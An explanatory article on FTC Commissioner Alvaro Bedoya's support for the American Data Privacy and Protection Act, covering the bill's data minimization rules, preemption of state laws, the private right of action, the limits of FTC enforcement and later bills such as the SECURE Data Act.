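# Alvaro Bedoya on a National Privacy Law and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act

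## What was the ADPPA, and why did Bedoya support it?

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) was a bipartisan 2022 bill that would have given the United States a comprehensive privacy law, with a single set of minimum rules for personal data across nearly the whole economy. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but Congress never enacted it. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar who had joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in spring 2022, supported the bill. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. It also does much of the work on consumer privacy, because no other federal agency has general responsibility for it.

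### The gap a national law would fill

Federal privacy law in the United States consists mostly of sectoral laws, each of which covers one kind of data or business. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's report *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), which accompanied the bill, lists the main ones. One statute covers health care providers, health plans and their business associates. Others cover student records, genetic information in employment and insurance, financial institutions, and credit reporting agencies. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers online services directed to children, but only protects children up to the age of 12. These laws leave a lot of data unprotected. For example, a clinic has to protect its record of a patient's visit, but often no sectoral law covers a phone app that logs the same visit through the patient's location.

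Outside the sectors with their own federal privacy laws, Americans depend on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The FTC can use it to pursue a company that breaks its own privacy promises, but no general federal rule requires companies to make such promises. The committee concluded that businesses could generally collect, share and sell data, including health information and location histories, without meaningful limits. By then, more than 100 countries had comprehensive privacy laws, and five states (California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut) had passed their own.

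Bedoya had worked on these problems for years before he joined the FTC. In his written answers to senators as a nominee in late 2021, *Questions for the Record from the Hon. Roger Wicker, Ranking Member*, he described his time as chief counsel to Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat. As a Senate staffer, he helped build a bipartisan group of senators who pressed for investigations of "stalking apps", which let abusers secretly track their victims. He then moved to Georgetown Law, where his team at the Center on Privacy & Technology studied government use of face recognition. The Senate narrowly confirmed him as a commissioner in May 2022 (Common Dreams, 2022), and he served until 2025.

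### What the bill contained

The relevant version of the bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), which the committee amended in July 2022 and formally reported that December. It applied to organizations that decide why and how to handle personal data, if they fell under the FTC Act, were common carriers such as telephone companies, or were nonprofits. It did not apply to government bodies. "Covered data" meant information that identifies a person or a device, or that someone could reasonably link to one, alone or in combination with other information. The definition included cookies, internet addresses and inferences about a person, but excluded de-identified data, most employee data and publicly available information.

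The bill's central rule was data minimization. A company could collect, process or transfer covered data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes, such as preventing fraud or carrying out a product recall. The bill prohibited any other use, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee explained that this held regardless of consent. Under the older approach, usually called notice and consent, a company may do almost anything it wants with data once it has disclosed the practice and the user has clicked "agree". Under the ADPPA, a map app could have used a driver's location to give directions, but it could not have collected the driver's contact list just because the driver had agreed to it.

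The bill set a tighter rule for sixteen categories of sensitive data, among them health information, biometric and genetic information, precise location, private messages, and anything about a person the company knows to be under 17. Companies could collect and process this data only when strictly necessary, and the permitted purposes did not include marketing or targeted advertising, as they did for other data. One category was a record of someone's online activities over time and across other companies' websites, which much targeted advertising relies on. So although one section of the bill allowed targeted advertising, subject to an opt-out, the next ruled out much of the data used for it.

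The bill generally required companies to get a person's "affirmative express consent" before passing their sensitive data to a third party, with exceptions for legal obligations, emergencies and a few other cases. To get that consent, a company had to ask in a standalone notice and describe the purpose in plain language. Refusing could take no more steps than accepting, and neither silence nor continued use of a service counted as consent.

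The ADPPA would also have given individuals the right to see, correct, delete and export their data, and to object to its transfer to third parties. It would have barred companies from targeting ads at anyone they knew to be under 17. Its strictest requirements applied to "large data holders", companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue that also handled the data of more than five million people or devices and the sensitive data of more than 200,000. Businesses with revenue of $41 million or less could have been exempt from several requirements if they also handled little data and did not earn most of their revenue from transferring it. Other provisions covered discrimination and the testing of algorithms.

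### How the bill fared in Congress

Congress had by then tried and failed for more than 20 years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reached the new agreement with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's leading Republican, and Roger Wicker, the leading Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Earlier attempts had failed over whether a federal law should displace state privacy laws (preemption) and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break it (a private right of action). The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) noted that commentators saw novel compromises on both issues.

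The bill moved quickly at first. Its sponsors released a draft on June 3, 2022 and introduced the bill on June 21, and the full committee approved it 53 to 2 on July 20. No comprehensive privacy bill had got that far in the committee before, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Pushes for Data Privacy Legislation*.

California was the main obstacle in the House. Its privacy law was the oldest of the state laws, and Representative Anna Eshoo of California proposed letting states continue to write stricter rules than the federal one. According to the R Street Institute's *Marking Up Momentum*, the committee rejected her amendment 48 to 8, and Pallone said it would undermine the bill. The committee made concessions, including letting California's privacy agency enforce the federal law. These did not satisfy the state's attorney general, who wrote to Congress with nine counterparts to complain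 that the bill set a ceiling on privacy rights instead of a floor.

Support in the Senate was also thin. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had her own privacy bill and said the ADPPA had "major enforcement holes". On August 25, forty-eight public interest groups urged the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, to move the bill forward, warning that failure could stall progress for years. The House never voted on the bill. The House committee filed its report on December 30, 2022, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few days later.

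### How Bedoya came to want a comprehensive law

When Senator Mike Lee asked for his position in late 2021, Bedoya replied that he "used to be a skeptic of federal comprehensive privacy legislation" but now strongly supported it, because he had come to believe that Congress had the will and the expertise to write a strong law. This suggests, though he did not say so, that he had doubted whether lawmakers would produce a good law more than whether the country needed one.

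In other answers from the same set, he told Wicker that broadband providers, technology companies, advertisers and retailers should ideally all meet the same standard. He wrote that the sectoral system "has its strengths, but clarity and uniformity is not one of ...". He also wrote to two senators that the country was in a privacy crisis.

Wicker asked Bedoya what a strong privacy law would look like. Bedoya warned that this was difficult to summarize in the abstract, then offered four principles. He was writing about half a year before the ADPPA's draft appeared, so he cannot have had its text in mind. The comparison below between his principles and the bill as the committee reported it is not Bedoya's, nor are its conclusions.

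**Technology-neutral scope.** Bedoya thought a strong law should not be tied to particular technologies and should anticipate future data streams, "particularly with respect to biometrics". The ADPPA did well by this standard. It covered data that could be linked to a person, whatever device or method produced it, and the FTC could have added new categories of sensitive data as new methods of collection appeared. For example, the bill did not cover a photograph on a public website, because it counted as publicly available information. But if a company made a face template from that photograph and could use it to identify someone, the template counted as biometric information and received the strictest protection. Because the bill excluded government bodies, however, it would have done little about face recognition searches by public agencies, the subject of much of his team's work at Georgetown.

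**Limits on collection and on later use.** Bedoya wanted "consent-based collection restrictions" and limits on how companies use the data they hold. In his answer to Lee, he said the law should protect people against the collection of sensitive information without their consent and against uses that a reasonable consumer would not expect. These are separate problems, since someone may willingly give a shop an address for a delivery but object when the shop sells it. The ADPPA restricted both collection and use, mostly by requiring that they be necessary. Consent mattered most when a company transferred sensitive data to a third party. A company that strictly needed sensitive data to provide a service could have collected it without separately asking permission, which is looser than what Bedoya described. But it could not have collected data it did not need, even with consent. On balance,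 the bill looks at least as protective as Bedoya's criterion.

**General fiduciary duties.** A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has to act in the interest of the person who relies on them. Bedoya wanted companies that hold personal data to owe general duties of this kind, such as loyalty. The ADPPA's first title is headed "Duty of Loyalty", but as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, it requires data minimization and bans certain specific practices without broadly prohibiting conduct that could harm individuals. Two Senate bills of the time went further. Cantwell's would have forbidden uses of data that cause or are likely to cause injury to the person concerned. Senator Brian Schatz's would have barred a provider from benefiting itself to a user's detriment where the result was foreseeable physical harm, or was unexpected and highly offensive. Both senators criticized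 the ADPPA for lacking such a duty. They had a point by Bedoya's standard, since he asked for *general* duties, and this is the clearest way the bill falls short of his list.

**Robust enforcement.** Bedoya did not define "robust" in this answer. The bill would have created a privacy bureau inside the FTC, allowed civil penalties from a company's first violation, and let state authorities sue. Injured individuals could also have sued after a two-year delay. Cantwell thought these measures were too weak. But Bertram Lee (2022), who testified on the June draft for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found the draft's enforcement mechanisms more varied than those in any of the five existing state laws.

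Bedoya told Senator Lee that consumers should know what data a company collects from them, what it will use the data for, who will receive it and when the company will delete it. The ADPPA required privacy policies to cover nearly all of this, though a company that could not state a retention period could give its criteria instead, and could describe most recipients by category. The bill only partly matched what he wanted for children. Bedoya told Senator Marsha Blackburn that existing protections should extend to more teenagers, "ideally through 17", but the bill's extra protections ended at a person's seventeenth birthday. He also wanted the law to cover companies that should know a user is a child, even if they do not. The ADPPA applied that standard only to the very largest social media companies. Other large data holders were liable if they knew a user's age or willfully disregarded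 it, and everyone else only if they actually knew it.

### The endorsement of August 2022

Bedoya backed the bill as a commissioner in August 2022, three weeks after the committee vote. The Federal Trade Commission had just issued its *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), a notice in which the agency asked the public whether it should write general privacy rules itself. Some critics thought the agency was getting in the way of Congress. In his reply, quoted in *FTC Launches Commercial Surveillance Rulemaking* (Gans and Hausknecht, 2022), Bedoya called the ADPPA "the strongest privacy bill that has ever been this close to passing" and hoped that it would pass soon. He promised that if it did, he would not vote for any FTC rule that overlapped with it.

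Bedoya called the ADPPA the strongest privacy bill to have come so close to enactment, which the committee vote made easy to defend. That is a narrower claim than calling it the strongest ever written, which it was not, at least on loyalty. His view of the bill's strength also had outside support from Lee, who had told the House in June that the draft was more comprehensive in scope than each of the five state laws and compared favorably with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, though specific provisions still needed work. Bedoya's endorsement seems to reflect his judgment, as a former Senate staffer, of what Congress could pass. The quoted passage does not explain how he weighed the missing duty of loyalty.

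### Why privacy laws are hard to write

About six weeks after the bill lapsed, Bedoya spoke at a Future of Privacy Forum event in the Senate office building where he had once worked. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2023), he disputed the common complaint that Congress does not understand technology. Critics usually cite the Stored Communications Act of 1986. At the time, people downloaded their email and the server then erased its copy, so Congress treated messages left on a server beyond a certain number of months as abandoned and gave them little or no privacy protection. That rule stopped making sense once people began to keep years of email online.

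Bedoya drew a different lesson from this example: "Be specific, and you'll write an instantly outdated law"; write broadly, and people will denounce the law as vague. He suspected that if Congress had written a broader provision in 1986, lawyers would have complained that they could not tell what it meant or how to advise clients to follow it. He offered no drafting formula, but suggested that researchers and congressional staff talk more, including about which products or technologies "truly deserve special, sectoral treatment". He evidently still saw a place for sectoral laws alongside a comprehensive one.

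He did not mention the ADPPA in these remarks, but his own criteria contain the tension he described. A law that anticipates future technologies has to use broad terms, and a general duty of loyalty is one of the broadest legal standards. In late 2021 he had told Senator Lee that a privacy law could stay flexible either through its own wording or "through expert rulemaking". The ADPPA used both methods for sensitive data by listing categories and letting the FTC add more later. For loyalty, its drafters chose specific prohibitions, which are easier for companies to follow than a general duty but will probably become outdated sooner.

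### The bills that followed

The next serious attempt came on April 7, 2024, when Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) describes it as building on earlier bills, especially the ADPPA. Cantwell's support was significant because she had been the ADPPA's most important opponent in the Senate. Congress did not pass this bill either.

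The current proposal is the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, which Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in 2026 after 15 months of talks within a Republican working group. It uses a different model from the ADPPA. In the transcript of the June 3 hearing, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing on SECURE Data Act* (Hendrix, 2026), Kate Goodloe, a software industry witness, explained that the bill follows the structure common to 21 of the 22 state privacy laws then enacted. Supporters consider this its main strength because businesses already know the rules. Pallone, who had sponsored the ADPPA, told the hearing that the new bill's "data minimization" lets companies collect and use whatever they like as long as they disclose it in the fine print. If he is right, the bill abandons the ADPPA's central rule and returns to notice and consent.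 Pallone still thought a compromise was possible, but Democrats complained that Republicans had excluded them from the drafting. As of that hearing, the bill was still before the subcommittee and had not received a committee vote.

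## Would he have let a federal law replace state laws, and let people sue?

As a nominee in late 2021, Bedoya told senators that a strong federal privacy law should replace state privacy laws, but a weak one should leave stronger state laws in place. He had generally supported letting individuals sue over privacy violations, but he saw good-faith arguments for limiting that right.

### Full and floor preemption

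When Congress passes a law on a subject that states already regulate, it can choose how much state law to displace. Suppose a federal privacy law lets a gym scan its members' fingerprints at the door as long as it tells them, but one state requires the gym to get each member's signed consent first. Under full preemption, the federal rule replaces the state's rule, and gyms in that state can stop asking for signatures. Under floor preemption, the stricter state rule survives, and gyms there must follow both. In either case, the federal rule would override a state law that let gyms scan fingerprints in secret.

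Businesses that operate in many states usually prefer full preemption because it lets them follow one set of rules. Floor preemption preserves the protections people have in states with strong laws and lets other states match or exceed them, but the rules still vary across the country.

### What Bedoya told the Senate

Senator Wicker asked Bedoya to say yes or no to whether Congress should pass a comprehensive privacy law that preempts state laws. Bedoya said yes, but added that "if the law were insufficiently strong, I would in turn support floor preemption." He gave Senator Lee essentially the same answer. At the time, only three states (California, Virginia and Colorado) had passed comprehensive privacy laws, so full preemption would have displaced much less state law than it would today.

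Wicker also raised the cost to small businesses, citing a study for California's attorney general which found that a company with fewer than 20 employees could spend up to $50,000 complying with that state's law alone. Bedoya agreed that consumers and businesses should ideally have one uniform law instead of a patchwork of state laws, and said it could include special provisions for small businesses. He would support similar provisions in any privacy rules the FTC wrote.

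He applied his condition on preemption to FTC rules too. If the agency were about to issue strong privacy rules, he would support preemption, but if its rules "would undermine important state protections", he would favor a floor. He also corrected what he had told Wicker in an earlier conversation, when he wrongly believed that FTC privacy rules would preempt state law by default.

Bedoya did not say in these answers how strong a federal law would have to be, or who should decide. He gave four principles for a strong law, but did not say whether a bill had to satisfy all of them before it could replace state law. The best clue is his answer about FTC rules, in which he compared the federal rules with the state protections they would displace. If he meant the same comparison to apply to legislation, a federal law would be strong enough as long as it did not take away important protections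 people already had. It would still be difficult to judge a federal law that was stronger than what most states have but weaker in some respects than the law of one large state, which is roughly the case Congress faced with California in 2022.

Bedoya was comfortable with variation between states on at least one subject, police use of face recognition. In the same set of answers, he told Wicker that there was no "one-size-fits-all approach" to regulating it. His center at Georgetown had publicly supported a Utah law that limited police searches to certain violent crimes and required notice to the people affected, but did not require a warrant. The center had supported stricter standards in other states. His main concern was that taxpayers did not know about these searches and should have the chance to decide on the rules. This is consistent with his wish for a uniform law, which concerned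 companies, not the police.

### What the ADPPA would have done to state laws

The ADPPA would have broadly preempted state privacy laws, with a long list of exceptions. The version reported by the House Energy and Commerce Committee barred states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions of this Act" or by rules issued under it. This would have displaced most of California's privacy law and the other comprehensive state laws, and prevented states from passing new ones on the same subjects.

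The Congressional Research Service counted sixteen categories of state law that the bill would have preserved. They included general consumer protection laws, civil rights laws, and laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches. The bill would also have preserved state privacy protections for employees and students, and state contract and tort law, which people use to sue over broken agreements and wrongful injuries.

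The bill also preserved a few state laws by name, including two Illinois statutes on biometric and genetic information and the section of California law that lets people sue after certain data breaches. The Illinois biometric law resembles the stricter state rule in the gym example, since it requires written consent before a company collects a fingerprint. Under the ADPPA, an Illinois gym would still have needed its members' signatures. But the exception would not have protected a copy of the Illinois law passed later by another state, so other states would have had little room to adopt the same protections.

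Small differences in wording could have changed how much state law survived. In a March 2023 letter calling for a single national standard, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) pointed to an amendment to the ADPPA proposed by Representative Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican. The amendment would have barred any state law "relating to any subject matter regulated under this Act". That wording is broader than "covered by", since a state law can relate to a subject without regulating the same conduct as the federal law. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a railroad safety case, the Supreme Court similarly held that "covering" a subject is more restrictive than relating to it, and that federal rules cover a subject only if they largely take over the subject of the state law. Courts might have read the ADPPA differently, but Armstrong's wording would have given businesses a stronger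 argument against state laws that only partly overlapped with the bill.

### The dispute over state laws

Pepper reported in *House Committee Advances Bipartisan Federal Data Privacy Bill to Full Chamber* that several California representatives feared the bill would weaken their state's protections, and that California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Diaz Barragán cast the only two votes against it. The ten state attorneys general who opposed the bill argued that states can respond more quickly when technology changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the bill would override state privacy laws and stop states from passing stronger ones.

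The attorneys general had a good argument that a federal law might be stronger than every state law when it passes but fall behind within ten years, and that full preemption would keep the states from filling the gap while Congress decided what to do. Bedoya's example of the 1986 email privacy law shows how long an outdated federal rule can last, though he did not connect it to preemption. The ADPPA partly addressed this concern by letting the FTC add new categories of sensitive data, but the agency could not have rewritten the whole law.

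Supporters of a single standard worried more about the 45 states that had no comprehensive privacy law in 2022. Almost any workable federal law would have been an improvement for people living there. A federal minimum that states could exceed would have helped them too, but many Republicans and businesses would not accept a national law without broad preemption. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the leading Republican behind the ADPPA, was still arguing in 2023, after the bill had lapsed, that widely varying state laws hurt small businesses, The Record reported. Twelve states had passed comprehensive laws by then.

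Some supporters of broad preemption were also unhappy with the compromise. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, welcomed the June draft in its *Review of the Proposed “American Data Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 1* (2022) but found that it did not adequately address preemption or private lawsuits. On the civil liberties side, the ACLU (2022) wrote to the committee's leaders two days before the vote, praising some of the bill's provisions and urging changes to others.

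### What his endorsement implies

Bedoya endorsed the ADPPA in August 2022, when its preemption clause was already public and controversial. He backed it again before a House subcommittee on April 18, 2023, about three and a half months after it had lapsed. The record of that hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Federal Trade Commission Budget* (2024), quotes him as "proud to support" the committee's bipartisan bill. He said he had many reasons and named two, that the bill called for an FTC division on youth privacy and marketing and that it directed the agency to hire psychologists. He did not discuss preemption in his oral testimony, although McMorris Rodgers had opened her case for the bill by calling for "a national standard".

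He presumably found the ADPPA's preemption acceptable, since he hoped the bill would pass quickly. His reason for accepting it is less clear. He may have judged the bill strong enough to meet the condition he had set as a nominee, and his praise for its strength supports that reading. Or he may have thought it fell short but was still worth passing because so many people had no state law to protect them. The sixteen categories of exceptions would have made either position easier to hold, because they left more state law in place than full preemption would have. His endorsement does not show that he preferred the bill's approach to a federal floor.

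### The right to sue

Lee also asked whether a private right of action, in any form, was a "necessary component" of a federal privacy law. Bedoya replied that he had generally supported such rights "as effective means to protect consumer privacy", but that there were "good faith arguments to limiting them". He did not say what those arguments were, which limits he would accept, or whether he would support a law without any right to sue.

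One argument for private lawsuits is that government enforcement is limited. People harmed by an unfair data practice cannot sue the company under Section 5 of the FTC Act, as FTC chair Lina Khan confirmed at the April 2023 hearing, and the agency cannot pursue every violation itself. At the same hearing, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter said that the FTC's privacy division had about 50 staff, compared with nearly 1,000 at Britain's data protection regulator. Consumer Reports (2025) told a congressional working group that the FTC would need reform and far more resources to be the main enforcer of a new privacy law, and that people should be able to protect their own interests without waiting for the government to act.

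Businesses fear that lawyers will bring class actions over technical violations that harmed nobody, and that companies will settle because a trial costs more. They also worry that courts in different places will interpret the same rule differently, which would undo some of the benefit of a uniform law. The Chamber instead emphasized the FTC's experience with privacy. Businesses' concerns are more serious when a law is new and broadly worded, because companies cannot be sure what it requires. These concerns are a better reason to delay the right to sue, or to give companies a chance to fix mistakes, than to deny people any right to sue.

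The ADPPA's sponsors settled on a limited right to sue. Starting two years after the law took effect, people could have sued in federal court, alone or as a class, for compensation, court orders and legal costs. They would first have had to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general, who would have had 60 days to decide whether to step in. Before seeking a court order, or suing a business that qualified for the bill's small-business protections, they would also have had to give the company 45 days to fix the problem. Companies with less than $25 million in annual revenue would have been exempt from private suits if they handled the data of fewer than 50,000 people and earned less than half their revenue from transferring data.

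The bill also restricted what people could sue over. They could have sued over violations of the tighter rules for sensitive data, discrimination and poor data security, among other things, but not under the bill's central rule, the general data minimization requirement. If a shoe shop had demanded its customers' job titles for no good reason, only government enforcers could have used that rule to stop it. Companies could generally still have enforced contract terms that sent disputes to private arbitration, except against people under 18.

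The ADPPA was also weak on damages. It offered compensation for harm but set no minimum amount, so many people whose privacy a company had violated would have struggled to prove a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit. The Illinois biometric law lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, which matters because the harm from a misused fingerprint is hard to measure in dollars.

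This compromise fits what Bedoya told Lee, since it let individuals sue and substantially limited when they could. But his answer was so general that many other versions would have fit it too.

### His condition and the SECURE Data Act

The current U.S. House proposal, the *SECURE Data Act* (2026), covers enforcement in section 12 and state laws in section 15. By Bedoya's reasoning, whether such a law should replace state laws depends on how well the rest of it protects people.

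Supporters can argue that a national law on this model would remove few existing protections, because it resembles most state privacy laws, and that it would give new rights to people in the 28 states without such a law. But if Pallone's criticism of its data minimization rule is correct, the bill would lack the limits on data collection and use that Bedoya wanted in a strong law.

One state protection that preemption could affect is the opt-out signal, a browser setting that tells every website a person visits not to sell their data, so they don't have to ask each company separately. California, Colorado and several other states require companies to honor these signals, while section 10 of the SECURE Data Act calls for a study of such tools. A federal floor would let those states keep their requirements. If Congress chose full preemption without an equivalent federal rule, their residents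 could lose a protection they already use, and supporters of preemption would have to argue either that it wasn't important or that the gains elsewhere were worth the loss.

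## Why did he want a new law when the FTC already had powers?

Bedoya thought the FTC's existing powers could not reach many of the privacy invasions Americans face. He still wanted the agency to use those powers while Congress debated a law. In August 2022, he voted to start work on general privacy rules.

### What the FTC can do under section 5

A practice is deceptive under section 5 if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. Deception cases are often the simplest privacy cases. For example, Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, promised to keep its users' health data private and then shared it with analytics companies, so the FTC could point to a broken promise.

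If a company has promised nothing, the FTC usually has to show that the company's conduct was unfair. It must prove that the conduct causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In August 2022, the FTC sued Kochava, a data broker, for selling location data that could reveal who had visited a reproductive health clinic, a place of worship or an addiction center. Most people have never heard of Kochava, so they could hardly have avoided it, but injury was harder to establish. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 because the FTC had not alleged a sufficient likelihood of harm, though he let an amended version proceed the next year. At a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing in April 2023, Representative Debbie Dingell asked the commissioners to set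 the legal standard aside and say whether the average consumer would find such sales unfair. Bedoya said yes, but the FTC has to meet the legal standard, which is stricter.

When the FTC wins or settles a case, it can order a company to stop the practice, delete data, and submit to regular outside assessments of its privacy program. It generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 because it had violated a 2012 FTC order. Some laws covering specific sectors do allow penalties for a first violation. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, paid $275 million for violating the children's privacy rule, with no earlier order against it. The FTC can also seek penalties from companies it has formally warned about a practice that it has already found unlawful in a litigated case, but this helps little with new kinds of data use.

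In its August 2022 notice, the Federal Trade Commission acknowledged that enforcement without penalties for first-time violations may deter too few companies and put careful ones at a competitive disadvantage. It added that ordering a company to improve its security after a breach does nothing about the data hackers have already stolen.

### The loss of section 13(b)

Shortly before Bedoya's nomination, the FTC also lost its main way of getting money back for consumers. For about 40 years, it had used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask federal courts to make companies return money they had taken unlawfully. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not allow this. Commissioner Slaughter told the April 2023 hearing that the agency had returned about $10 billion to consumers in the decade before the ruling. She said companies had less reason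 to settle now that they faced only an order to stop.

After the *AMG* ruling, the FTC could still seek money under section 19, but that route is slower and, unless a company has broken a specific rule, requires evidence of dishonest or fraudulent conduct. FTC chair Lina Khan said the ruling was why the agency was not seeking money from Kochava.

In late 2021, Bedoya told Senator Lee in *Questions for the Record* that section 13(b) had been "a critical tool" and that he supported the FTC's bipartisan effort to regain the power to seek monetary relief. Lee asked whether Congress should attach procedures to protect due process. Bedoya said he always supported due process but worried that a procedure like section 19's would needlessly delay refunds to victims. Earlier that year, the House had passed a bill to restore the power, but the Senate never passed it.

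Restoring section 13(b) would probably help fraud victims more than people whose privacy a company has violated. A court can calculate what someone paid for a fake cure much more easily than it can put a dollar value on the sale of a record of their clinic visits, a difficulty the FTC raised in the notice.

### Why FTC rules were not enough

The FTC can also write rules for a whole industry, and it can seek penalties the first time a company breaks one. Under section 18 of the FTC Act, it has to follow the Magnuson-Moss procedure, named after a 1975 law. Suppose the agency wanted to stop flashlight apps from collecting their users' locations. It would have to:

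1. Publish an advance notice describing the subject, its objectives and the alternatives under consideration, and send it to the relevant congressional committees.
2. Publish a proposed rule, with reason to believe that the practice is unfair or deceptive and also "prevalent". The evidence can be past FTC orders or other signs of a widespread pattern.
3. Take written comments and offer an informal hearing, with a limited right to cross-examine witnesses.
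4. Issue a final rule that defines the forbidden practice specifically, and defend it in court if someone challenges it.

APA rulemaking is simpler. The FTC publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, without having to show that a practice is prevalent or hold a hearing with cross-examination. Congress let the FTC use this procedure for children's privacy in 1998. Even this procedure can be slow. The FTC began reviewing its children's privacy rule in 2019, received more than 170,000 comments, and did not finish until January 2025.

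Senator Wicker asked Bedoya whether FTC privacy rules could substitute for legislation. Bedoya wrote that they could not, because the agency could only reach prevalent unfair or deceptive practices, a category that "likely does not encompass the full range of privacy invasions" that Americans face. He told Senator Lee that Congress should give the FTC rulemaking power under the Administrative Procedure Act to implement any privacy law it passed.

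A faster procedure would not have been enough. As Slaughter explained to the House subcommittee, the FTC can only use a rule to ban what section 5 already forbids. If collecting a flashlight app user's location does not cause substantial injury, the FTC cannot ban the practice, even with evidence that many apps do it. Congress can ban it without first showing that it injures anyone, and the ADPPA's data minimization requirement would have done so.

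Bedoya saw some use in Magnuson-Moss rulemaking. He told Lee that he supported the FTC's 3-2 decision in 2021 to drop some procedural requirements it had added itself. He wanted the agency to be "nimble" and thought the statutory requirements, which the FTC could not change, remained robust.

### What he took from LabMD

Lee also asked about LabMD, a medical testing company. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with the personal information of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable data security program. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not specify what LabMD had to do. Lee called this an abuse of power and asked what Bedoya would change to prevent another.

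Bedoya replied that the case showed that section 5 was "less than an ideal means" of protecting data security. He concluded that Congress should pass "strong and detailed data security legislation".

The court's decision was narrower than this suggests. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, and rejected the order because it was too vague, so the FTC could respond by writing more specific orders without a new law. But Bedoya had a good point about companies that aren't under an order, because a statute can set out the rules for all of them in advance. Without one, a clinic that wants to know what section 5 requires has to piece it together from orders against other companies, many of them settlements that no court has tested.

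The ADPPA would have done this only in part. It also required "reasonable" security, but listed what that included, such as assessing vulnerabilities, training employees and disposing of data a company no longer needed. The FTC could have added technology-neutral rules on how to comply.

### How the ADPPA would have changed enforcement

The ADPPA would have treated any violation of its terms as a violation of an existing FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which would have removed several of the obstacles Bedoya had described. The FTC could have sought penalties for a first violation (up to $46,517 per violation in 2022) if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. It could also have sought refunds under section 19 without proving dishonesty, and it would not have needed to prove substantial injury. In the flashlight example, the FTC would have had to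 show only that the app collected location data it did not need for a permitted purpose.

The bill gave the FTC APA rulemaking power for particular provisions, including the list of sensitive data. For the data minimization requirement, it required the agency to issue guidance, which would not have bound companies or courts as a rule does. Bedoya seems to have wanted more, since he supported APA rulemaking to implement a privacy law and mentioned no exceptions. The bill would also have left the FTC's ordinary fraud cases as they were, so Congress would still have needed to repair section 13(b).

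More powers would also have meant more work for a small agency. Frank Pallone told the April 2023 hearing that the FTC had fewer than 1,400 employees, fewer than it had 45 years earlier. Slaughter had pointed out that its privacy staff was much smaller than Britain's. Bedoya testified that FTC staff were working overtime despite "pretty substantial ongoing resource constraints". The ADPPA called for a privacy bureau similar in size to the agency's existing bureaus for consumer protection and competition, a huge expansion. But Congress would have had to provide the money separately, and the hearing gave little reason to expect that it would. The FTC had asked for $590 million for 2024, an increase of $160 million. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the full committee, said the agency would first have to convince her that it was putting consumers ahead of the Biden administration's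 agenda.

### Why he voted to start writing rules anyway

The FTC issued its commercial surveillance notice on August 11, 2022, by a 3-to-2 vote. Bedoya voted for it with the other two Democrats, Khan and Slaughter. Republicans Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented.

Bedoya's vote was consistent with what he had told senators he would do. He wrote to Senator Jerry Moran in late 2021 that "in an ideal world" the FTC would wait for Congress to pass a comprehensive law and then write rules under it. But in the same answer he said that the country was in a privacy crisis, which justified using the authority the agency already had. He gave Wicker the same explanation.

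It is less clear that the timing made sense. No comprehensive bill was close to passing when Bedoya answered Moran, but one was by August 2022. In his statement on the notice, he wrote that the country still lacked a modern data security law, a baseline privacy rule and civil rights protections suited to the digital age. He called this "a landscape ripe for abuse" but did not repeat the word "crisis".

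Wilson worried most that opponents of the ADPPA would use the notice as an excuse to derail it. Bedoya answered with his promise not to vote for overlapping rules. He wrote that there were "no grounds" for citing the FTC's work to justify delaying the bill. According to ITIF's *FTC Announcement Highlights the Need for Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2022), he repeated the promise at the press conference. ITIF thought the notice should push Congress to act sooner, before regulation became even more complicated.

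Bedoya's promise mattered more than one commissioner's usually would, because Khan and Slaughter could not have passed an overlapping rule without him if Phillips and Wilson kept voting no. But Wilson's concern was political, and the promise could not stop a reluctant member of Congress from pointing to the FTC as a reason not to act. There is little sign that this happened. The bill's main obstacles, in California and in the Senate, predated the notice.

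Phillips objected more fundamentally, arguing that privacy rules involve trade-offs between privacy, innovation, jobs and prices, and that elected legislators should make them. In his view, the notice recast the FTC "as a legislature". He cited *West Virginia v. EPA*, decided six weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court required agencies to show clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. He also complained that the notice asked 95 questions without indicating what rules might follow. He thought it would have been better to ask about something definite, such as the information that exercise apps collect.

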